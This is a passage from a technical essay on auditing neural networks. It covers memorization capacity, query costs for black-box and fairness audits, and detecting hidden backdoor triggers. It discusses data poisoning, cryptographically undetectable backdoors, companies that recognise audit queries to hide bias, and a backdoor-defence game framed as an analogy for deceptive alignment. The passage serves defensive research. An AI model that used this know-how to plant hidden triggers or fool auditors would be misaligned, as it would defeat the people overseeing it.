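| Compare two halves of a list of length 4d | At least d² examples | Not compared | Constant number of examples |
| Run of about log n adjacent bits out of n, at a fixed place | Gradient descent fails at any polynomial size | Polynomial size and time | Polynomial size and time |
| Pattern in one of k patches of d values, noise variance σ² | At least σ²k²d examples | At least σ²kd, at most σ²k(k + d) | At most σ²(k + d) |
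| Reproduce a one-filter network with D features at each of r uncorrelated positions | Not compared | Exactly r times as many as convolutional | Of order D, if the filter width matches |

*The rates leave out constant factors, and the upper bounds for the patch task also leave out logarithms.*

In Mori and Weber's model, locality separately affects how many examples the learner needs. If the learner's filter is wider than the one that produced the labels, the number rises from order D to order D log D. A wider filter can contain the correct narrow one at several offsets, and in their numerical solutions the learner stays between mirror-image options until small differences in its random initialization move it towards one of them.

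Photographs, however, are strongly correlated across space, which reduces the advantage of sharing filters. A shared filter makes the same mistake everywhere, so when neighbouring positions look alike its errors add up, whereas the errors of separate filters partly cancel. Mori and Weber's formula gives the convolutional network a final error 3.2 times that of the locally connected one, assuming noisy labels, six positions, a correlation of 0.5, a target filter of scale one, and the same small learning rate for both networks. When Mori and Weber tuned the learning rate for each network separately, the locally connected one did better in short training runs and the convolutional one in long runs.

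I would not rely heavily on these savings in an audit. They are largest when the task was designed to match the constraint, and they concern average error on typical inputs. A network can have a tiny average error and still behave strangely on a very rare input.

### Networks that fit random labels

Local windows and shared filters leave a convolutional network enough room to memorise arbitrary labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained convolutional image classifiers on photographs with random labels, and the networks fitted the labels. The labels had nothing to do with the content of the photographs, so the networks must have memorised them.

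The storage ceiling makes the result less surprising. A random labelling of 50,000 photographs in ten classes contains about 166,000 bits of information, and Neyshabur's convolutional network has about 140 times as many bits in its parameters. The experiment is also evidence of a high VC dimension. For yes-or-no labels, Sauer's lemma implies that any hypothesis space able to produce at least half of all labellings of n inputs has a VC dimension of at least about n/2.

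One lesson from later work is that the classical argument, that a network does well on new data because its capacity is small compared with the number of examples, is inadequate. The same architecture that generalises from true labels can fit random ones, so capacity can't explain the difference. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) also makes this point. Any explanation has to involve the data and the training method, including training's preference for simple functions.

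Memorisation can also be useful. Feldman and Zhang (2020) found experimental support for the idea that real data has a long tail of unusual cases, which a network has to memorise to generalise well. If so, an architecture with no room for exceptions would lose accuracy on those cases, and an auditor can't treat every exception as a fault.

### Room on top of a correct classifier

An auditor most wants to know how much freedom a network still has once it behaves correctly on ordinary inputs. Manoj and Blum defined a measure of this freedom, called memorization capacity, while studying data poisoning. In data poisoning, an attacker adds mislabelled examples bearing some mark to the training set, so that the mark triggers a backdoor in the trained network.

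Their setting has a hypothesis space H, a distribution of typical inputs and a correct yes-or-no classifier h* that belongs to H. We look for disjoint, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k such that, for each of the 2^k ways to assign one label to each set, some classifier in H

- gives every input in each set the assigned label, and
- agrees with h* on typical inputs with probability 1.

The memorization capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. The sets are irrelevant in that their labels don't affect performance on typical data.

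For an attack, the relevant sets are those that the attacker can reach. Manoj and Blum model a mark as a patch, meaning a change to the input that leaves its true label the same. Each permitted patch, applied to all typical inputs of the class that the attacker wants misclassified, gives one set. They prove two theorems about a learner that looks for a classifier with the fewest training errors:

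- If the capacity over these sets is at least one, some permitted patch allows a successful backdoor, no matter how much clean data the learner collects.
- If the capacity over these sets is zero, no attack of this kind can succeed.

They also prove that a capacity of k permits k backdoors at once.

Half-spaces give an example of zero capacity. In two dimensions, suppose the inputs fill a disc, and H consists of all classifiers that draw a straight line through the centre and answer yes on one side. One of these classifiers is correct, and inputs exactly on its line don't count. Suppose also that a typical input has some probability of landing in any small region of the disc. Turning the correct line by any angle, however small, gives a classifier that disagrees with the correct one on two wedges. Typical inputs sometimes land in those wedges, so the two classifiers agree with probability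 less than 1. Only the correct classifier meets the requirement of agreement with probability 1, which leaves no room for arbitrary behaviour. Manoj and Blum prove this for convex regions in any number of dimensions.

The VC dimension of these classifiers is 2 in the plane and d in d dimensions, so it can be large even when the memorization capacity is zero. Memorization capacity never exceeds the VC dimension. The two differ because VC dimension depends only on the hypothesis space, while memorization capacity also depends on the correct classifier and on where the typical data lies. If typical inputs occupy only s of the d dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s, provided the data keeps some distance from the true boundary and a patch may add anything to the input that preserves the true label. If typical 1,024-pixel images vary in only 100 directions, for example,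 the capacity is at least 924. The classifier's weights in the unused directions don't affect its output on typical images, so they can be set to respond to a mark.

Capacity can be above zero even when typical data covers the whole domain. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, the correct classifier switches between yes and no s times, and H allows up to d switches. Manoj and Blum show that the capacity is then at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. An exception at a single number uses two switches, one to enter it and one to leave, and a single number has probability zero. With s = 2 and d = 10, the capacity is at least four exceptions.

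Memorization capacity counts only classifiers that are correct on typical inputs with probability 1. A half-plane turned by a millionth of a degree errs on very few typical inputs, but it does err, so it doesn't add to the capacity. Zero capacity therefore rules out exceptions that cause no errors on typical data, but not a classifier that is wrong on one typical input in a billion. An auditor with a limited number of queries would probably miss that error too.

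Manoj and Blum also describe a case where restricting the set of classifiers H makes poisoning visible. In this linear classification task, a gap separates the two classes, and patches can move an input by no more than the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean examples. If the learner limits the size of the weights to match that distance, and there are enough clean and poisoned examples, no permitted classifier can fit the whole training set with the required margin. The result is a training error that clean data would not have produced.

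They do not calculate the memorization capacity of any neural network. The storage ceiling applies, but it is far too high to be useful, because a single backdoor needs a capacity of only one.

We can calculate the memorization capacity exactly for the ring of 16 bits. Suppose the typical inputs are all the rings with an even number of ones, so the 32,768 rings with an odd number never occur. An unrestricted yes-or-no classifier can give either answer for each of these unseen rings, so its capacity is 32,768. If the classifier must give the same answer for every rotation of a ring, the unseen rings fall into groups of 16 and the capacity drops to 2,048.

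Suppose instead that the classifier is a single output unit whose receptive field covers 15 of the 16 sites, as it would after seven layers of width three. It can apply any rule to those 15 bits, so its VC dimension is 2¹⁵ = 32,768. But its memorization capacity is zero, because every setting of the 15 bits occurs in exactly one typical ring, and correct behaviour on typical rings therefore determines the whole rule. An eighth layer extends the receptive field to all 16 sites. With enough channels, this doubles the VC dimension to 65,536 and raises the memorization capacity from zero to 32,768.

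Locality can remove all the room for arbitrary behaviour if typical data already contains every pattern that a unit can receive as input. This is easy to achieve when each unit receives only a few bits, but no collection of photographs comes close to containing every possible 3 by 3 window of greyscale pixels.

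## Does knowing the architecture make black-box audits cheaper?

A small hypothesis space helps a black-box auditor if a few answers reveal many others. In the ring of 16 bits, we can count how many queries each constraint saves. Suppose the auditor knows which constraint the map satisfies, chooses the input rings, sees all 16 output bits for each one, and wants to identify the map completely.

With no constraint, the output for one ring says nothing about the output for any other, so the auditor has to test all 65,536.

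If all sites share one rule, the output for a ring also gives the output for each of its rotations, so the auditor needs one query for each group of rings that are rotations of one another. There are 4,080 groups of 16 rings. Rings that repeat a shorter pattern have fewer distinct rotations and form smaller groups: 30 of eight rings, three of four, one of two, and two with a single ring each (all zeros and all ones). The auditor therefore needs 4,116 queries in total.

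If each site has its own rule for a window of three bits, each rule is a table of eight entries. Each query reveals one entry per site, so the auditor needs at least eight queries. Eight are enough because the pattern 00010111, read in a circle, contains every window exactly once: 000, 001, 010, 101, 011, 111, 110 and 100. The auditor writes this pattern twice around the ring and rotates it one step after each query, so that every site receives every window. If all sites share one rule, the first query is enough, because it shows the rule's output for all eight windows.

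| Constraint | Queries, 16 sites | Queries, 32 sites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65,536 | 4,294,967,296 |
| One shared rule | 4,116 | 134,219,796 |
| Windows of three | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Locality saves far more queries than sharing one rule across sites, but adding layers widens the window and removes most of that saving. With enough channels, a stack of L layers can apply any rule to a window of 2L + 1 sites. Auditing separate rules for windows of w bits takes at least 2^w queries. Auditing a shared rule takes at least 2^w / 16, because one ring contains at most 16 different windows.

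| Layers | Window | Separate rules, queries | One shared rule, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | At least 32 | At least 2 |
| 4 | 9 | At least 512 | At least 32 |
| 7 | 15 | At least 32,768 | At least 2,048 |
| 8 | Whole ring | 65,536 | 4,116 |

### Small spaces that need many queries

The number of functions in a hypothesis space is a poor guide to the number of queries an auditor needs. An auditor can identify a threshold on the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 with ten questions, but identifying an interval on the same numbers takes all 1,000 in the worst case. If the true interval is empty, so that the function never outputs yes, the interval containing only 501 remains possible until the auditor asks about 501, and the same is true of every other number. The auditor needs 1,000 questions even though there are only 500,501 intervals, counting the empty one, which is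 fewer than the 524,288 possible combinations of 19 yes-or-no answers, and even though the VC dimension of intervals is only 2.

Learning theorists measure this difficulty with the star number. It is the largest number of inputs for which the hypothesis space contains a base function and, for each input, another function that differs from the base on that input and on none of the others. The star number is 2 for thresholds and 1,000 for these intervals. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) extends the star number to comparisons between groups of people. One term in the paper's lower bound on the number of audit queries is, up to constants, the smaller of this extended star number and 1/(2ε), where ε is the permitted error.

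The intervals show where 1/(2ε) comes from. If the auditor only wants to know what share of the numbers get a yes, to within one percentage point, they can ask about every twentieth number, which takes 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50 questions. Accepting a small error eliminates most of the questions. But if all the answers are no, the interval could still contain up to 19 of the 1,000 numbers, so the auditor can't rule out a small exception.

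### When the company can change its model

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies an auditor who wants to know the demographic parity of a company's model, which is the share of one group that gets a yes minus the share of the other group that does. It lies between −1 and 1. The auditor knows the hypothesis space and how each group is distributed, but not which function the company uses.

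If the company keeps the same model, random sampling gives the answer to within ε after about 1/ε² queries per group. This works for any hypothesis space, so the auditor doesn't need to know the architecture.

Knowing the architecture can still save queries if the space of possible models is simple. Yan and Zhang's example is a linear classifier with d features that follow a known bell curve in each group. The auditor searches along each feature's axis, repeatedly halving the range to find the point where the classifier's answer changes. With ten features and an error of 0.001, their formula gives about 300 queries per group, compared with around a million for random sampling.

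For spaces with high capacity, they proved that no such saving is possible in the worst case. If the VC dimension d is at least 1,600 and ε is at most 1/40, then any strategy with a budget below the order of min(d, 1/ε²) has more than a one in eight chance of missing by more than ε on some model and population. At an error of 2 percent, 1/ε² is 2,500. The network with 1,322 parameters that can label 10,000 inputs in every possible way has a VC dimension of at least 10,000, well above that.

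The hypothesis space matters more if the company may change its model after the audit. Yan and Zhang assume that the new model must give the same answers to the auditor's queries, since the auditor could repeat them. The company can therefore switch to any function in the version space. The diameter of the version space is the largest difference in demographic parity between two functions in it, and is at most 2. An estimate is manipulation-proof if it is within ε of the true value for every function in the version space, which is possible only if the diameter is at most 2ε.

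Estimating parity can take many more queries if the company can change the model after the audit, as long as it keeps its earlier answers, than if the model is fixed. Suppose one group has 1,000 members, the model could accept any subset of them, and it always rejects the other group. If the model is fixed, a few dozen random queries give the first group's acceptance rate to within 25 percentage points. But if the company answers no to the first 500 queries, it can later accept the other 500 members, so the rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent.

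Yan and Zhang define the cost of auditing a version space V recursively:

- Cost(V) = 0 if the diameter of V is at most 2ε.
- Otherwise, Cost(V) = 1 + min over queries x of max over answers y of Cost(V[x, y]), where V[x, y] is the set of functions in V that answer y to x.

In other words, the auditor picks the query whose least helpful answer leaves the least work. For a finite hypothesis space H, Cost(H) is exactly the number of queries that the best deterministic strategy needs in the worst case. Yan and Zhang proved two upper bounds on it, up to constant factors:

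- ln|H| / ε²
- θ(ε) · ln|H| · ln(1/ε)

The first bound comes from choosing a sample large enough that every function in H has a sample parity within ε of its true parity. A replacement model that gives the same answers as the original on the sample has the same sample parity, so its true parity can differ from the original model's by at most 2ε.

In the second bound, θ is the disagreement coefficient, which is the largest value of a ratio for any function in H and any r of at least ε. To calculate the ratio, we take all the functions that differ from a given function on at most a share r of inputs, find the share of inputs on which at least one of them differs from it, and divide by r. The coefficient is about 2 for thresholds and about 1/ε for intervals, because a short interval could be anywhere. The second bound is therefore most useful when exceptions can occur only near a known boundary.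 With an error of 0.01, and ignoring constants, it is about 1,000 times lower than the first for thresholds and about 20 times lower for intervals.

Both bounds depend on the architecture through ln|H|, which is at most 0.69 times the number of bits in the parameters. For Neyshabur's convolutional network at 16 bits per parameter, ln|H| is at most about 16 million. With an error of 0.1, and ignoring its constant, the first bound is about 1.6 billion queries for this network and about 280 billion for the fully connected one. Locality and weight sharing lower the bound by a factor of nearly 180, but it is still too high to be useful.

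The number of queries actually needed may be much lower, but it is hard even to approximate, so Yan and Zhang also give a practical method. The auditor guesses a function, then trains two models that agree with the guess on a set of test inputs, one with the highest possible parity and one with the lowest. If the two parities are more than 2ε apart, the auditor adds inputs on which at least one of the models differs from the guess and trains again, until the gap is small enough. The auditor then sends the test inputs to the company. If the answers match the guess, the audit ends. Otherwise, the auditor makes a new guess and starts again. Godinot and colleagues think this takes too much computation for large models, because the auditor has to train so many copies.

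### When every labelling is possible

Godinot and colleagues found the exact diameter for a hypothesis space that contains every possible labelling. If the auditor has tested a share q₁ of one group and q₀ of the other, the diameter is 2 − (q₁ + q₀). The company could say yes to everyone untested in the first group and no to everyone untested in the second, or the reverse, and these two models are as far apart as possible. Testing 10 percent of each group therefore leaves a diameter of 1.8, and reducing it to 0.1 requires testing 95 percent of each.

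The formula depends only on how many people the auditor tests in each group, not on which people they choose or whether they use earlier answers to choose them. So no strategy can beat random sampling with the same number of queries in each group. An auditor who doesn't know the hypothesis space has to allow for every labelling, so they can't beat random sampling either. Knowing the hypothesis space is necessary for a more efficient audit, but the theorem doesn't show that it is sufficient.

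Parameter sharing alone changes little. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier gives the same answer for every rotation of a ring, and the two groups are the rings with an even and an odd number of ones. Testing about 412 rings then has the same effect as testing about 6,554 without this constraint, but the diameter is still about 1.8.

To see what happens between very small and very large spaces, Godinot and colleagues analysed a toy model they call a dictionary. A dictionary with memory m stores the labels of m inputs and outputs no for all others, so its VC dimension is m. Their example has 1,000 inputs, 300 in one group and 700 in the other. If the auditor has left u₁ and u₀ inputs untested in the two groups, and m′ is the memory minus the number of yes answers so far, the diameter is

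min(u₁, m′)/300 + min(u₀, m′)/700.

The table gives the diameter when every answer has been no. A proportional audit tests the same share of both groups. The best split tests the smaller group first, because each query covers a larger share of a smaller group.

| Memory | 100 queries, proportional | 100 queries, best split | 300 queries, proportional | 300 queries, best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
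| 100 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 1.61 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 0.71 |
| 700 or more | 1.80 | 1.67 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

Godinot and colleagues' text gives a diameter of about 1 for the best audit with 300 queries and a memory of 500, but their formula gives at most 0.71. With a memory of 100, the diameter is below 0.5 before the auditor makes any queries. With a memory of 700 or more, the formula is the same as for a space that contains every labelling.

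Real models can't produce every labelling of all inputs, but they may not need to. Godinot and colleagues consider a hypothesis space that can fit any answers on the tested inputs while predicting a chosen target on the rest with an error rate e. Suppose the target can be either group membership or its opposite, the groups are equally large, and the auditor tests a share q of each. The company can then choose which group to favour and switch to a model that predicts yes for nearly all the untested people in that group and no for nearly all those in the other. The diameter is at least 2(1 − q)(1 − 2e), which is 1.62 if q is 10 percent and e is 5 percent. (The general bound in Godinot and colleagues' paper is weaker, and falls to zero or below when the auditor tests both groups equally.) Convolutional networks can memorise random labels, so they may well be able to fit any answers on the tested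 inputs. Whether they can also predict group membership on the rest depends on the data.

### Experiments on tabular data

Godinot and colleagues also measured how much room real models leave for manipulation. They used three datasets, each with its own prediction task: which of 395 students pass an exam (StudentPerf), which of 6,172 defendants reoffend (COMPAS) and which of 22,268 people earn at least $50,000 (AdultIncome). They tested linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. Across these four families, they tried 500 combinations of settings, such as the maximum depth of a tree, and treated each combination as a separate hypothesis space.

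For each space, they drew random audit sets containing 10 percent of the data and calculated the average diameter, which they call manipulability. They measured capacity by how well the models could fit random labels. Manipulability rose with capacity on all three datasets. On StudentPerf and AdultIncome it came close to the maximum of 2. On COMPAS the effect was weaker, and no space had a capacity above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

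Linear models had very low manipulability on the two larger datasets but were harder to audit on StudentPerf, where they have enough capacity to fit much of the data. The difficulty of auditing a hypothesis space therefore depends on the number of possible inputs as well as on the model.

The spaces whose models were most accurate on new data mostly had near-zero manipulability, although the results for StudentPerf were mixed. An honest company that only wants an accurate model would therefore tend to choose a space that is easy to audit. But a dishonest company could choose the most manipulable space in the same family and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy, except with decision trees and linear models on StudentPerf.

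Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access. Their results also suggest that regulators could require companies to use low-capacity hypothesis spaces, which would put honest companies at little disadvantage on datasets like COMPAS and AdultIncome. It is unclear whether this would work for images or text, because Godinot and colleagues did not test convolutional networks or transformers, and none of the four model families they tested uses local windows or shares weights across positions.

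### The cost of finding a rare trigger

Demographic parity is an average, so even a manipulation-proof estimate of it reveals little about hidden behaviour. Ajarra and Basu point out that a model's behaviour on inputs with negligible probability barely affects such a measure. An auditor looking for a trigger has to find at least one input that sets it off.

If a trigger appears in a fraction p of random inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor needs 1/p tests on average to find it, and about 3/p for a 95 percent chance. If the trigger appears in one input in a million, a 95 percent chance takes about three million tests. Random testing doesn't use the architecture, so these numbers are the same for every network with the same trigger frequency.

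An auditor who chooses inputs deliberately can do much better than random testing only if the hypothesis space links the output on the trigger to outputs on other inputs. Without such a link, if the trigger is equally likely to be any of N inputs, the best strategy is to test them one by one. This takes about N/2 queries on average, half as many as random testing.

Parameter sharing links shifted copies of the same input. On the ring, it reduces the number of possible triggers from 65,536 to 4,116. For black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels that wrap around, there are 1,024 shifts, so the number falls from about 10³⁰⁸ to about 10³⁰⁵.

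Locality can provide a much stronger link. Consider a convolutional layer with a single 3 by 3 filter, a bias and a ReLU, applied to images with 256 shades of grey. Before the ReLU, a unit's value is a weighted sum of its nine pixels plus the bias. The sum is largest when every pixel with a positive weight is white and every pixel with a negative weight is black, so if any window makes the unit positive, some black-and-white window does too. There are only 512 black-and-white windows, and they fit into two 32 by 32 images. An auditor who sees the layer's outputs can therefore check with two queries whether any of the roughly 5 × 10²¹ possible windows activates the unit.

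This link no longer holds when the network has a second layer. Suppose the trigger is a window with particular shades c₁ to c₉. For each pixel xᵢ, one unit computes ReLU(xᵢ − cᵢ) and another computes ReLU(cᵢ − xᵢ). Their sum is the distance between xᵢ and cᵢ. A unit in the second layer subtracts all nine distances from 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 for the exact trigger and 0 for every other window. This network needs 18 filters with nine weights and a bias each, plus 18 weights and a bias in the second layer, or 199 parameters in total.

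The same architecture can detect any of the 5 × 10²¹ windows, or none, depending on its parameters. To confirm that a network has no trigger and always outputs zero, the auditor has to test every window. One image contains 900 windows, so this takes at least 5 × 10¹⁸ images, or more than 160,000 years at a million images per second. Knowing the architecture therefore doesn't make a complete black-box audit feasible, even with both constraints in force and a hypothesis space that is tiny by the standards of neural networks.

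### Checking the declared architecture

The reduction in queries also depends on the company describing its architecture truthfully. If a ring map has one shared rule and windows of three, one query identifies it. But the company could add a component that changes the output for one particular ring, which no map with these constraints could do. The one-query audit would almost certainly miss it, and the auditor would need to test all 65,536 rings to rule out every such addition.

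Queries can show that a company's declaration about its architecture is false. If shifting an input doesn't shift the output, the map is not equivariant, and if changing a distant pixel changes an output, the receptive field is larger than the company said. But even if every test agrees with the declaration, an untested input may violate it. Confirming an architecture through queries alone is therefore as hard as ruling out a hidden trigger in a model that could compute any function.

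A company can also cheat with the correct architecture. The consistency rule assumes that the company answers the auditor with the model it is using at the time. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that recognises the auditor's queries and gives them special answers. The auditor checks whether the answers fit any model in the set they would expect from an honest company. If the company knows this set, it can pick a model from it that looks fair and answer as that model would. A hypothesis space that the company declared therefore offers no protection, because the company knows what it contains.

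Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that the auditor should instead collect correctly labelled examples and keep them secret. A company that changes its answers to look fair will get more of these examples wrong, and the auditor can flag it if the error rate is too high. In their experiments, the company could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. They tested budgets from 100 to 5,000 queries. For a convolutional network that classified whether people in photographs were smiling, the difference the company could hide shrank towards zero as the budget grew. In the other three cases, including a different task for a convolutional network, the company could still hide some of the difference. The auditor's test used only the labels, not the fact that the network was convolutional.

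Two recent papers propose ways to verify which language model is behind an online service. The method in *KBF* (2026) asks the service about facts at the edge of a known model's knowledge and compares its answers with that model's. It detected all 155 substitutions in its main test, and found that 7 of 28 services from unofficial resellers did not match the models they claimed to offer. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) proposes checking a service's declared settings, such as how much text it accepts, and testing how it splits text into tokens. In a trial on ten known models, seven matched their declarations exactly, two differed in precision, one matched partly and none contradicted its declaration.

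These methods can show that a service doesn't match a known model or its declared settings, but they don't reveal the architecture of an unfamiliar network. Godinot and colleagues suggest that, instead of giving auditors more access, companies provide certificates, which are proofs that an auditor can check with little effort. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that cryptographic proofs of this kind already exist for some fairness properties, but that they need the company's cooperation and aren't yet widely used.

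## Can a small function class make hidden triggers detectable?

To approve a network in advance, an auditor has to rule out a trigger among all possible inputs, which is infeasible for the 199-parameter detector of greyscale windows. Judging each input as it arrives is a narrower task, because the auditor only has to decide whether the network is treating that one window as an exception. A small function class helps far more with judging single inputs than with approving the network in advance.

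Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, show that slightly enlarging a function class can make advance approval infeasible. They studied threshold circuits, which are networks whose units output 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Some functions that circuits with s units and n input bits can compute have a short certificate, a set of labelled examples that no other function in the class fits. If the class allows one more unit, every certificate for these functions must include all 2ⁿ inputs. This is because the extra unit can detect any single input and override the output there, and each example rules out only one of these 2ⁿ possible changes. A similar result holds for a simplified transformer with one extra attention head and six extra values per token. In their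 experiments, some transformers trained to recognise correct binary additions made no errors in extensive checks but did make errors on a larger test set.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in any model so that no efficient tester can find it through queries. For certain training methods, even someone with the weights and the training data can't efficiently distinguish the altered model from one trained honestly. These results apply when the auditor doesn't have an input that triggers the backdoor.

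### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore studied a defender who does have the input. They describe the problem as a game about functions that output yes or no, all from one hypothesis space:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
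2. A random draw from this distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses an altered function f* from the same space. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the distribution.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to work out which.

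The defender can read the full description of the function, including its weights, and can run it on as many random inputs as they like. But they never see the other function, so they can't compare the two. A random guess is right half the time. The hypothesis space is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

It matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing the trigger. Suppose the hypothesis space contains the 65,536 functions that each return yes on exactly one ring of 16 bits, and all rings are equally likely. If the attacker could see the trigger x* first, they could pick an f that returns yes only on x* and an f* that returns yes only on some other random ring. In both cases the defender would receive a function that returns yes on one random ring and, almost always, an input on which it returns no. The defender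 could do no better than guess, even though the VC dimension of this space is only 1.

When the attacker has to choose f first, the trigger is almost certainly a ring for which f outputs "no", so the altered function has to output "yes" for it. The defender can flag any input for which the function outputs "yes" and will be wrong in only one of every 65,536 games.

### When detection is possible

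Christiano and colleagues' central theorem assumes the defender has unlimited computing power. If the hypothesis space has VC dimension d, the best defense fails against the strongest attacker with probability at most 15dε and at least (d − 1)ε/2, with both bounds capped at the 50 percent failure rate of guessing. The defense's probability of success therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d.

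The defender tries to predict the original function's output on the suspicious input. They run the function they received on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and give the results to a learning algorithm, which makes the prediction. They repeat this many times with new samples and flag the input if most of the predictions differ from the received function's output on it.

Suppose the defender has received f* and the trigger. A sample of 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a one in five chance of including any input on which f and f* differ. Most samples are therefore labeled exactly as f would label them, and the algorithm learns from them as if it had f. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that some algorithm, given m − 1 examples, predicts the answer on a new random input with an error rate of at most d/m. The trigger was a random input, drawn after the attacker chose f, so the bound applies to it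 too. Taking a vote across samples keeps the occasional contaminated one from deciding the outcome.

With d = 10,000 and ε = 10⁻⁸, each sample contains 20 million inputs and each prediction is wrong at most 0.05 percent of the time. With enough votes, the defender wrongly flags an ordinary input at most 0.1 percent of the time and misses a trigger at most 0.2 percent of the time. The coin flip makes the two cases equally likely, so the defender's overall error rate is at most the average of these two bounds, 0.15 percent.

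The lower bound comes from a set of d inputs that the hypothesis space can label in every possible way. The attacker makes all but one of them rare, with probability ε each, chooses their labels at random, and changes only the trigger's label. The altered labels look as random as the originals, so the defender can only guess when given a rare input.

| Largest share of altered inputs, ε | Inputs in each sample | Best method's failure rate, VC dimension 10,000 | Random tests for a 95 percent chance of hitting an altered input |
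|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 | About 50% | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 200,000 | 0.5% to 15% | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 20 million | 0.005% to 0.15% | 300 million |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 billion | 0.00005% to 0.0015% | 30 billion |

*The last column assumes that the altered function uses its whole allowance ε.*

Rarer triggers are harder to find by random testing but easier to detect in this game, because the defender's samples are less likely to contain them. An exception that affects one input in 10,000 would contaminate most samples large enough to learn from. The defender doesn't need larger samples for rarer triggers, because a method that works for exceptions affecting up to one input in 100 million also works for all rarer ones. Samples of 20 million inputs therefore keep the failure rate at or below 0.15 percent even if the trigger is one image in 10³⁰⁰.

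At 16 bits per parameter, the 199-parameter detector's architecture has a VC dimension of at most 3,184. If all windows are equally likely, the same samples of 20 million are enough to keep the failure rate to at most 0.05 percent, whereas an audit in advance has to cover 5 × 10²¹ windows. The defender also doesn't need to know any correct answers, because they compare the network only with copies learned from its own outputs.

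### What a smaller space adds

Memorization capacity measures whether a hypothesis space can fit an exception. This theorem assumes that it can, and addresses whether the exception can be detected. A smaller space, as measured by VC dimension, extends the detection guarantee to more common triggers.

We can compare Neyshabur's three networks using the storage ceilings on VC dimension, treating each network as a yes-or-no classifier with 16-bit parameters. For a failure rate of at most 1 percent, the guarantee covers only triggers rarer than about one input in 35 billion for the convolutional network, about one in 83 billion for the locally connected network, and about one in 6 trillion for the fully connected network. Even for the convolutional network, each vote requires a sample of almost 7 billion inputs.

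This leaves a wide range of triggers that are too rare for a few million random tests to find but too common for the guarantee to cover. The true range may be narrower, because the VC dimension can be well below its upper bound and learning algorithms often do better than worst-case theory predicts.

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center, argues that training should remove triggers in this range. Its reasoning is that a network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters and that the training set grows in proportion to that number, so an exception more common than 1/d would show up often in training, and training would correct it. This seems reasonable for models with at least as many training examples as parameters, but many image classifiers have far fewer examples. Neyshabur's convolutional network has 1.45 million parameters, while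 CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. An exception that affects one image in 200,000 would probably never appear in training, even though it is about seven times as common as one in 1.45 million.

Learning new copies from scratch also takes a lot of compute. Christiano and colleagues describe an alternative in which the defender draws a random function near the one they received, with closer functions more likely, and checks whether the two agree on the input. The failure rate is worse by only a logarithmic factor if the defender uses a suitable starting distribution over functions. In practice, slightly perturbing the network's weights might approximate this without retraining.

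### Defenders with limited computing power

The learning algorithm behind the theorem takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a hypothesis space efficiently defendable if some method can keep the failure rate within any chosen limit δ in polynomial time, provided ε is small enough. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length and of 1/δ.

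Any efficiently learnable space is efficiently defendable. A space is efficiently learnable if, for every function in it and every distribution of inputs, a polynomial-time algorithm can with high probability find a nearly correct function from random labelled examples. The defender uses this algorithm instead of the exponential one and takes a vote as before. One example is a single 3 by 3 filter followed by a threshold, which is a linear classifier with nine weights and a bias and can therefore be learned quickly. Its VC dimension is 10, so at ε = 10⁻⁶ the general bound on failure is 0.015 percent.

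A function class can be defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least if programs can consult a shared table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of 2ⁿ functions, each of which looks up its answers in a different part of the table. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* and the defender can accept everything. We can extend the class by giving each function one exception, written explicitly in its description. The attacker now has valid choices, but the defender only has to read the description and check whether the input is the exception.

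Defence is infeasible if the attacker can hide the exception inside the computation. Christiano and colleagues proved this for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's output on a single input so that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing at detecting the change, even when given the full circuit and the trigger.

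A function class can include fairly large circuits and still be small enough to make hidden triggers detectable in principle. A million bits can describe such a circuit, and they limit the VC dimension to a million. If the circuit has 1,024 input bits, all inputs are equally likely and the attacker changes one answer, the theorem for defenders with unlimited computation gives a failure rate below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The function and the input contain all the information needed to detect the trigger, but extracting it could take an impractical amount of computation. To guarantee a practical defence, an architecture that limits the number of parameters would also have to stop attackers from hiding triggers in this way.

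### Defences that read the structure

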